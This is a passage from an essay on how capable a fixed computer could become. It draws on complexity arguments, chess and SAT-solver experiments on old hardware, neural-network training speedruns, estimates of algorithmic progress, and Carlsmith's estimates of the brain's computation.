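where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and researchers choose the other five numbers to fit the results. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, and E is what remains. It is an extrapolation, and it applies to one design of model trained in one way on one kind of text. The other terms show how much larger a model of that design must be to come closer to E. A different design could have smaller values of A and B and reach the same error with less computation, so the formula gives no minimum for programs in general.

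A limit on prediction is also not a limit on skill. A perfect predictor of chess games between beginners would predict their blunders, so its score would not measure how well the same machine could play with a program designed to win.

### Do hard problems put a limit on intelligence?

Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that AI can't become much more capable than people. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam points out that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. If designing an intelligence took n² steps, he argues, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. This is because doubling the AI's ability lets it solve a problem only √2, or about 1.4, times as large, and 1.4 is 70 per cent of 2. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, similarly argues that some mathematical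 problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs.

The writer Gwern sets out the reasoning in full in *Complexity no Bar to AI* in order to reject it. Its main steps are:

1. Most of the problems that an intelligent agent has to solve are in hard classes, such as those at least as hard as everything in NP.
2. An agent can solve such problems only when they are small.
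3. The best agent will therefore solve problems only slightly larger than the others can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

The third step is convincing for problems that take 2ⁿ operations. A program a million times more efficient can handle only about 20 more items, such as 120 cities instead of 100. For a problem that takes n² operations, the same gain allows inputs a thousand times larger.

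Gwern objects to the first step because the theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Real tasks seldom require an exact answer or a worst-case guarantee. Programs for checking logical formulas have no good worst-case guarantee, but engineers use them every day in computer security and theorem proving because the formulas that come up in practice are easier than the worst ones. In the travelling salesman problem, accepting an approximate answer can save a lot of computation. Li and colleagues report that finding the shortest route through 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. Gwern mentions an approximate solution for 1,904,711 stops that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length.

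The travelling salesman may be a favourable example, though. Li and colleagues surveyed 118 problems and found that only about a fifth had gained much from approximation. Of the problems with no known fast exact method, between a quarter and a third had a fast approximate one. They conclude that many of the functions that neural networks learn will probably lack guarantees of accuracy too. But the survey counted only algorithms with a proven limit on their error, so it weakens Gwern's reply less than it may seem to. It would exclude the formula-checking programs, which are useful anyway. The theorems don't settle the main question, which is whether the cases that an AI meets in practice are as hard as the worst ones.

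The fourth step fails wherever there is competition. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak chess rating of 2882 with Komodo, the strongest program of 2016, rated 3358. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game. If every game ends in a win or a loss, this becomes a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. Programs now play both chess and Go better than any person, although both games belong to hard complexity classes when the board can be of any size. This is also a difficulty for Myhrvold's argument. Gwern replies to the fifth step that small advantages accumulate, as an extra one per cent a year does for an investor.

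Some of his other replies don't apply to a fixed computer. He objects that an AI could acquire more hardware or run as millions of copies, but notes that Naam's assumption of fixed resources might suit an AI permanently confined to one machine. The ceiling is defined for exactly that case, so Naam's assumption is justified here. Even on a single machine, an AI can still use approximate solutions, take advantage of typical cases being easier, and benefit from small advantages. Better code can also bring constant-factor speedups that asymptotic limits don't show.

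These replies show that worst-case theorems don't place the limit near human ability, but the replies don't estimate where it is. Gwern thinks anyone who wants to limit an AI by its computing resources would need a much more detailed analysis, starting with how much performance on a range of actual tasks improves with better algorithms.

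## How much more have better programs got out of the same hardware?

The simplest way to measure the gain from better algorithms on actual tasks is to run a new program on an old machine. If it does much better than the programs of the machine's own day, the machine was always capable of at least that level of performance. People have tried this, or simulated it, with chess, logic problems and the training of neural networks.

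### Chess on old computers

In August 2020 a forum author who posts as hippke published *Measuring hardware overhang*. Forecasters use the term "hardware overhang" when enough computing power is available but the algorithms use it badly. The test used Stockfish 8, a leading chess program released in 2016. hippke simulated older computers by limiting the number of positions the program could examine in a game, which has much the same effect as slowing the processor. Slowed versions of Stockfish then played about 10,000 matches against each other and against older programs. The results gave Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64 per cent. hippke used old benchmarks to convert positions to MIPS, and MIPS to years.

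At 68 MIPS, Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2,850, about the same as Kasparov's in 1997. The 486-DX4, a desktop processor from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. On this estimate, an ordinary PC could have played at the world champion's level three years before Deep Blue beat him. At the speed of a Pentium II, a common processor in 1997, Stockfish 8's rating was still about 3,000.

Moravec calculated that a general-purpose computer would need 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue. If 68 MIPS are enough, his figure was about 44,000 times too high as an estimate of the minimum, though correct for the methods of 1997. The comparison is rough because hippke's figures rely on ratings from games between programs, and a rating of 2850 among programs may not equal 2850 among people.

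A year later hippke revised the result in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. This time the speeds came from running Stockfish on old processors, without the detour through MIPS. Kasparov's level moved from 1994 to 1997. Programs of the day didn't reach it on a PC until about 2006, so the gap shrank from about 15 years to about 10. The post also lists the rating at each speed:

| Positions examined per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 | Points lost by the last fourfold slowdown |
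|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 34 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 228 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 536 |

The revised date of 1997 is hard to reconcile with the speeds in the same post. A 386 from 1989 examined about 1,000 positions a second. At three minutes a move, a usual pace for tournament chess, that comes to 180,000 positions, which by the table should give Stockfish 8 a rating of nearly 3,000. A processor from eight years before Deep Blue's victory would then have been fast enough. The revised date seems to be based on a much shorter thinking time. In every version of the estimate, a good PC of 1997 was fast enough, but the versions differ by years on how much earlier a PC would have been.

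These estimates also assume more memory than most of the old machines had. The experiments changed the speed but kept the memory constant, which hippke admits may be unrealistic for very old machines. Stockfish normally sets aside 128 megabytes for positions it has already examined, and few PCs of the 486 era had that much, though it was possible. This probably matters little, since hippke reports elsewhere that changing the amount shifts the rating by only a few points. Another error makes the old machines look weaker than they could have been, because Stockfish had to be adapted to their processors' smaller instruction sets, and hippke guesses that a version written for them would run a few times faster.

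Programs that depend on a large neural network do worse on old machines. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with such a network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000. Some of its networks might not have fitted on an older PC.

Every figure here is a lower limit on what the old machine could do. Stockfish 8 shows that the limit for a 1997 PC was at least 2850, and probably well above that. A better program might reach 3300 on the same PC, and nobody has proved that even perfect chess is beyond it. The experiments also don't show that today's programs have as much room for improvement as those of 1997 did. Chess programmers may since have found most of the possible improvements. hippke suspects that they have on very slow machines, where "improvements will never go to infinity", and guesses that the total gain will stay below a factor of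 a thousand.

### An old program on a new computer

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked hippke for the opposite experiment, which became *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The experiment used Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, because early versions of the obvious choice, Fritz (1997), couldn't communicate with modern testing software. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games it played overnight against a then-current version of Stockfish.

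A clean sweep shows which program is better, but not by how much. Rebel 6 was rated 2415 on a Pentium from the mid-1990s, and Stockfish 13 was rated 3544 on a modern machine. At that gap, the weaker program should draw about one game in 2,200. Rebel ran on faster hardware in this match, so its rating must have been above 2415, but measuring the improvement would have taken days of computing.

The same difficulty arises when expressing progress as a multiple. Calling a new program 50 times as efficient means comparing the work both programs need to reach the same level. If the old program can't reach that level in any reasonable time, the multiple is enormous or undefined. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44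 in seven years. They warn that this may greatly understate progress, because AlexNet's level was already within reach at the start. The gain would be far larger for an ability that no earlier method had.

Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Over those eight years, the number of positions a good desktop processor could search each second rose about 8-fold, from 10 million to 78 million. Given 8 times the computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points. That is half the difference between the two versions on a list that rates many programs, and 30 per cent of the larger difference that Stockfish's developers measure by playing versions against each other. Better algorithms therefore account for 50 to 70 per cent of the progress, depending on the ratings used. All these games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the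 result may not hold for longer ones.

### Old and new solvers for logic problems

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran SAT solvers on an old machine. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for a way to set each variable to true or false that makes the whole formula true. Solvers of the early 1990s set one variable at a time, worked out which other values that choice forced, and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. Around 2000, programmers added "clause learning", in which the solver works out which choices caused a contradiction and records a rule against that combination, so that it doesn't repeat the mistake elsewhere in the search.

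The old machine was a Pentium III from 1999 running at 467 megahertz with 1.5 gigabytes of memory. The new one was a 2019 server with a 2.6-gigahertz processor and 128 gigabytes. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas, and the table shows how many it solved.

| Solver | Machine of 1999 | Machine of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
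| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On the old machine, new solvers raised the best result from 73 formulas solved to 106. Moving the old solvers to a new machine raised it only to 93. Fichte and colleagues conclude that the algorithms contributed at least as much as the hardware. But the two contributions don't simply add up, since new solvers alone gained 33 formulas and the new machine alone gained 20, while together they gained 122. Most of the progress came from new solvers that could exploit the new machine, so it can't be credited to either alone.

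The best program also changed with the machine. The three modern solvers finish in reverse order on the two computers, and siege goes from last among the old solvers to first. Russell and Subramanian allowed a constant factor in their definition because of this kind of sensitivity to the machine. The change in ranking also suggests that the 1999 machine could do better than 106, since nobody in 2019 was writing solvers for a Pentium III.

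Fichte and colleagues are cautious about how widely their result applies. They had trouble finding old solvers that still worked. The source code of siege seems to be lost, and another well-known program would not run on any recent version of Linux. Their formulas came from competitions held in 2012 or earlier, and they chose the set after testing it with Glucose, which solved 189 of the 200. A set that a modern solver can nearly finish may favour modern solvers. The experiment also counts formulas solved within a time limit, so it gives no factor comparable to Stockfish's 32.

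### Training a network faster on the same chips

For neural networks, the best records of progress on constant hardware come from "speedruns", competitions to train a model to a set standard in the least time. The longest-running one, Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, began with a language model of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of GPT-2. Competitors must train a network on eight Nvidia H100 processors until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, is 3.28 or less on a collection of web text called FineWeb.

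The first program took the equivalent of 45 minutes in early 2024, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a new record of 77.34 seconds. The same eight chips therefore did the same job 35 times as fast after a little over two years. Training is itself the task in this competition, so it runs on the target machine and counts toward the time.

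Some of the improvement came from learning more with each step. One example is Muon, a method for adjusting the model's parameters, which was later used to train Kimi K2, a very large language model. Other changes only made better use of the chips. Competitors stored some numbers in 8 bits to save memory and bandwidth, and the AI system *Aster* (2026) cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by loading data more efficiently and avoiding repeated calculations. A count of arithmetic operations might not show these gains, but on a fixed computer they matter as much as any others because they shorten the running time.

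Similar competitions use other models. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* uses a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) uses one that makes predictions from databases of linked tables.

| Model | Hardware | First time | Record | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Eight H100s | 45 min | 1 min 17 s | 35 times |
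| Tabular | One L40S | 74 min 19 s | 55 s | 81 times |
| Relational | One H200 | 41 min 20 s | 5 min 6 s | 8 times |

Such multiples depend heavily on how good the first program was. The same problem affects a test that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs on each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up for real training.

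It is less clear what hardware stayed constant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes the task as optimising a "CPU-only small language model training implementation", so the code runs on an ordinary processor, without the graphics chips that do most AI training. The 2026 article says that the test is the same for each model but doesn't name the machine. A faster processor would speed up the starting code too, so it would have little effect on the ratio. Extra cores might raise the ratio, because the improved code could use cores that the starting code leaves idle.

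If the machine did stay the same, its ceiling on this task was at least 52 times the speed of the starting code throughout the period. In May 2025, Anthropic's reference solution, written by an expert, had reached 4 times that speed. Using that solution to estimate the ceiling would have given a figure at least 13 times too low.

### Gains paid for on other machines

In a speedrun, the target machine has to do the training itself. The ceiling has no such requirement, so the machine can run a model that somebody else trained on thousands of chips. Much of the visible progress on small computers has come from running models trained elsewhere.

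In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. One of its measures was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4, which Epoch lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, answered 31 per cent of them correctly in June 2023. Among models with only about 33 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 scored 47 per cent in September 2024, Qwen3 scored 66.8 per cent in April 2025 and EXAONE 4.0 scored 74 per cent in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent seven months earlier, in December 2024.

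Part of the gain in this comparison comes from running the same card for longer. Qwen3 and EXAONE 4.0 were tested as reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they can take many times as long as Qwen2.5 on the same question. At 16 bits each, 33 billion parameters also take up 66 gigabytes, about twice what the RTX 5090 holds, so its owner has to run a compressed version that may score slightly lower. Epoch adds that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, which could make the real lag longer than 6 to 12 months.

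One entry in Epoch's data is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on answers written by its much larger model, R1. This is called distillation. The resulting model scored 62 per cent on the science questions, against 47 per cent for the ordinary Qwen2.5 of that size. It takes up no more memory than before, but the improvement depended on the computation DeepSeek had already used to train and run R1.

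The graphics card could not have done this training in a reasonable time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) takes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as typical of a notable training run in 2023. A V100 at full speed would need four years for that. A small computer's performance may therefore improve every few months as long as someone else pays to train the models it runs.

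The "densing law" describes this improvement as a steady trend. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density by comparing its size with that of a reference model that performs equally well. If a model with 8 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 16 billion, its density is 2. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the highest density across 29 openly available models doubled about every 3.3 months. A machine's memory limits how many parameters it can hold, so rising density means better performance from the same memory. But density doesn't account for the computation used in training. A developer can raise it by training a small model for much longer or on the output of a larger one, without finding a better method. *Densing Law of LLMs* also concedes that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability, so the densities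 are relative and depend on the benchmarks.

Even the chess results depend partly on other machines. hippke explains that Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, because long ones would take too much time. A programmer in 1994 could have run Stockfish 8 on a 486, but couldn't have played all those test games on one. With the right program, the PC could have played above Kasparov's level, but people at the time probably had too little computing power to find such a program.

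Finding a better program can take far more computing than running it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI coding agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the NanoGPT task that counts training steps instead of seconds. They made about 10,000 runs, which took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The best result fell from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a drop of 2 per cent. At the speed of the main competition's records that month, 14,000 chip-hours would be enough to train the small model more than 70,000 times.

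### Gains that appear only at large scale

The most quoted estimate of progress in language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They used the published results of several hundred models to calculate that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible by measuring the *compute-equivalent gain* of each. A new method that needs a tenth of the computation to reach the same loss has a gain of 10.

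They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent. Most of the newer components gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. The separate gains, including the step from the earlier LSTM design to the Transformer, multiplied to 21.7. When they made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9, because several improvements partly overlapped. Published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces and mixture-of-experts designs, raised the total to about 76. That left a factor of 290 unexplained.

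Their explanation is that the largest gains grow with the amount of computation. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and fitted a curve to each. Suppose the loss above its irreducible minimum is a × C^(−p) for the old design and b × C^(−q) for the new one, where C is the computation used in training. Setting the two losses equal gives

gain = (a ÷ b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows without limit. If the gain grew as computation to the power 0.2 (an invented figure), every 100,000-fold increase in computation would multiply it by 10.

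In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. The combined gain from most of the other changes did not grow in this way. The gain from a new rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data did grow. The earlier rule was fitted on small models and worked well for them, but it wasted more and more computation as models got larger.

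When the gains are extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the new rule 3.7 and everything else 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that total comes from the Transformer and the new rule, whose gains grow with the size of the training run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a V100 at full speed completes in under two minutes, the total gain over the same period is only a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 that Gundlach and colleagues allow for ten years of better hardware.

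The larger numbers call for caution because the biggest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about six orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues find that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller. Ho and colleagues, however, had looked for changing exponents in the historical results and found the effect negligible. I give more weight to the direct experiment, because new methods and larger budgets arrived together over those years and their effects are hard to separate statistically. But nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as Transformers. Researchers long thought that one simple training method was much worse than its modern replacement for training Transformers, until a 2025 experiment with the right settings found very little difference.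 Better settings for LSTMs might also shrink the gap.

The rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. For example, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers seems to grow by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

If a small fixed computer has to train its own models, its gain from a decade of research may be closer to 20-fold than to 22,000-fold. If it only runs them, the relevant scale is that of the cluster where they were trained. The 33-billion-parameter models on Epoch's gaming card benefited from inventions that help at 10²² FLOP, although the card itself will never perform a training run of that size. The finding of Gundlach and colleagues therefore implies that the best programs for a small computer depend more on larger computers, but it doesn't lower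 the upper bound on what the small computer can do.

It may also say more about what researchers looked for than about what exists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and expresses an extreme version of it as

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. If A is 100 and T is 10, the capability is 100, and better algorithms add nothing until T exceeds 100. But the paper offers another explanation for the pattern. Computing budgets were growing quickly, so researchers had good reason to develop methods that suit large budgets. Had budgets stayed small, they might have found more that works at small scale. The speedruns are weak evidence for this. Once people competed on eight chips, they found a factor of 35, although it measures time instead of FLOP and includes a good deal of work on using the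 chips better.

### Has any of this progress levelled off?

The NanoGPT record fell from 45 minutes to 3 between early 2024 and January 2025, then hardly moved until July. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalls the impression that it had saturated. Within the next three months the record fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds, and over about eight months after that it nearly halved.

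Progress has slowed, though. The record time fell by a factor of 15 in the first year and by a factor of 2.3 in the seventeen months from January 2025 to June 2026. Individual records now save a second or two. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes dozens of failed experiments before a small change to the model's attention mechanism saved 0.6 seconds. The slowdown could mean that the limit is near, or only that competitors have used up the ideas that are easy to find.

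The competition that counts training steps gives some reason to prefer the second reading, because a better searcher later improved on the agents' result at the same task. The agents had reached 2,930 steps after two weeks of work. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared 18 models. The best run by Claude Fable 5 needed only 2,726 steps, while most of the other models did no better than the earlier agents.

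In the relational competition, the way runs are timed now makes further progress hard to measure. The original program needed 10,500 training steps to reach the target. The record program first checks its model after 100 steps, when the model is already well past the target. It may therefore have reached the target earlier, but competitors can't find out without changing how often it checks. Checking also takes up 60 per cent of the record time.

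Chess shows a different kind of flattening, in which a single program gains less and less from faster machines. The table of ratings shows this for Stockfish 8 with each doubling of speed. Newer programs have still improved on the same hardware, and at the speeds of 2020 Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8. The point where the gain from a doubling falls below 70 points also varies between programs. It was about a million positions a move for Stockfish 8 and about 4 million for Houdini 3, a program from 2013.

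Only the series for stored facts is flat. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared the factual knowledge of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Under the densing law, models of a given size should have improved by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured improvement was about 1.6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though small models improved rapidly on reasoning tests over the same period. Unrelated facts, like random answers, have little pattern for a better program to exploit.

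## What does the human brain show about the ceiling?

Running Stockfish 8 at the speed of an old PC showed how well that PC could have played chess. But people still outperform programs at many tasks. A human brain is also a physical system with limited hardware, so its abilities are evidence about what limited hardware can do. Suppose F FLOP/s are enough to reproduce what a brain does when it reviews a scientific paper. Then a fixed computer with F FLOP/s, and enough memory and bandwidth to use them fully, has a ceiling at least as high as a human reviewer's performance.

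Like any working example, the brain gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. The best program for the same machine might review papers far better than any person.

The argument also assumes that a computer can in principle perform any cognitive task that a brain can. Carlsmith takes this for granted, as most scientists do, although the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose have disputed it. He defines tasks by their inputs and outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the machine is conscious or works anything like a brain. One example is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and writing a review within a week that is as good as an average reviewer's. His F has to be enough for any single task that a typical brain can perform, including learning a new one, but it doesn't have to be enough for one program that combines the talents of every physicist, novelist and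 surgeon.

### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating F. His "mechanistic method" adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre to the synapses, where it makes each receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second on average, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.

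The simplest model uses one FLOP per arriving spike, to add the spike's effect to the receiving neuron's voltage. Allowing 100 FLOP per spike would cover more complicated effects at the synapse and several theories of how synapses learn, and raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The model must also calculate when each of the roughly 10¹¹ neurons fires, and the cost depends on how much detail this takes:

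| Model of a neuron | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 1 ms | 10,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of electric currents through the cell membrane | 0.1 ms | 1,000,000 | 10¹⁷ |

Both calculations give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith takes as the method's result. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he did not choose the low and high values independently. He started from one FLOP per spike and noticed that allowing up to 100 would cover most of the models he thought plausible.

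The range could be too low. A model that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. One research group needed a neural network running at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

It could also be too high, as Carlsmith illustrates by applying the method to a V100. The chip has about 2×10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. An investigator who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The V100 performs 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses may be a similar mistake. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same quantity. One study that Carlsmith cites described the activity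 of a local network of thousands of neurons with only about ten variables.

Neuroscientists can't yet answer this question by building a working model of a whole nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had produced a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

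### Scaling up from the eye

The "functional method" avoids the question of detail by starting from a job that programs can already do. Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain, each carrying signals about one patch of the image. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. Doing this ten times a second for a million patches takes 10⁹ calculations a second.

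The brain exceeds the retina by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on whether you compare neurons, mass, energy use or synapses. Moravec's figure for the retina therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will be and adapts to changes in light. More recent neural networks that predict the firing of individual retinal cells would need about 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina. Scaling up those figures gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a higher requirement, since nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

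He also makes an estimate from the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for ten pictures a second. He assumes that a human-level classifier would need 100 times as much, and that classifying pictures takes up 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. With other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

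Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". His main worry is that the one per cent may not mean anything. Asking how much of the visual cortex a classifier replaces may be like asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" It isn't clear that any fraction would be right, even one that sounds as cautious as "surely at least a millionth".

### What 20 watts can pay for

The "limit method" starts from the brain's energy supply. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 in both cases. Two possible states of the cell have become one, and nobody can tell from the result which it was before. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total disorder to fall, so the machine must release heat into its surroundings to make up for the loss. The least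 heat it can release per bit is

k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. The brain works at about 310 kelvin, which gives 3×10⁻²¹ joules per bit. It uses at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Dividing 20 by 3×10⁻²¹ gives a maximum of about 7×10²¹ bit erasures per second.

If the brain worked like an ordinary computer, this would also limit its FLOP/s. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit number erases at least 8 bits, so the energy would be enough for at most about 10²¹ such operations a second. Practical digital circuits also erase bits in intermediate steps. An efficient design for 8-bit multiplication erases about 512 bits, which reduces the maximum to about 10¹⁹.

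But the brain may work differently, and a count of its erasures doesn't measure how much computation it would take to replace the brain. The philosopher of physics David Wallace gave the example of splitting a number into its two prime factors. Each product corresponds to exactly one pair of primes, so in theory a machine can find the factors without erasing anything, but an ordinary computer would still need a great many FLOP. Any calculation can in principle run in a reversible form, which keeps enough information to recover its inputs and needs only a fairly modest amount of extra time and memory.

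Carlsmith illustrates this with his earlier bridge comparison. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. Then 100,000 bricks are enough to build another, provided the old bridge was made of brick. If it was made of steel, the amount of mortar doesn't determine how many bricks would be needed to replace the steel.

Converting erasures to FLOP/s requires assuming that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce it. Several physicists told Carlsmith that this was likely. They pointed out that reversible computing requires extremely precise hardware, whereas the brain is warm and noisy and relies on diffusing chemicals. A single spike in the cortex releases more than 10¹⁰ times Landauer's minimum. Each molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, supplies about 36 times the minimum,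 and 20 watts corresponds to about 2×10²⁰ molecules a second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much as one FLOP, which would put the requirement below 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith finds these arguments fairly strong but notes that they hardly depend on Landauer's principle. They rest on how wasteful the brain's known mechanisms are, so an unknown and much less wasteful mechanism could undermine them.

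Even a strict limit of this kind would show only that some machine of 7×10²¹ FLOP/s or less can match a brain, given enough memory and the right program. It would not set a ceiling on what a computer can do.

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a limit on the hardware itself. A computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre can perform at most 5×10⁵⁰ operations a second and store about 10³¹ bits. That speed is 5×10³⁶ times that of a V100. His calculation rules out some imaginable machines, but it doesn't help find the ceiling of a fixed computer, whose speed is already known and is far below the limit.

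### Comparing lines of communication

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, also suggested a "communication method", which compares the brain with a computer by how fast each moves data. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, notes from conversations in 2019 and 2020, he estimated that the brain sends about 10⁹ bytes a second over long distances and 10¹¹ between nearby neurons. A V100 GPU can exchange about 3×10¹¹ bytes a second with other chips and 10¹² with its own memory, so both of its rates are higher than the brain's.

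If two computers are similar in one respect, it is reasonable to guess at first that they are similar in others. A designer who is good at moving information is probably about as good at processing it, and would gain little from processors that sat idle waiting for data. By this reasoning, the brain's computing capacity would be about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

AI Impacts reached a higher figure by comparing the brain with supercomputers. It counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and found that eight supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP for each such step. Applying this ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not examine either estimate closely. The ratio of communication to computation in computers has also changed over time, so it is hard to say which machines should be compared with a brain.

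### How much do the estimates agree?

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes and neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's retina | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict retinal cells | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Functional | Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10¹³–3×10¹⁷ |
| Limit | Energy supply and bit erasures | 10¹⁹–7×10²¹ |
| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | 10¹⁴ or less |
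| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10¹⁶–3×10¹⁷ |

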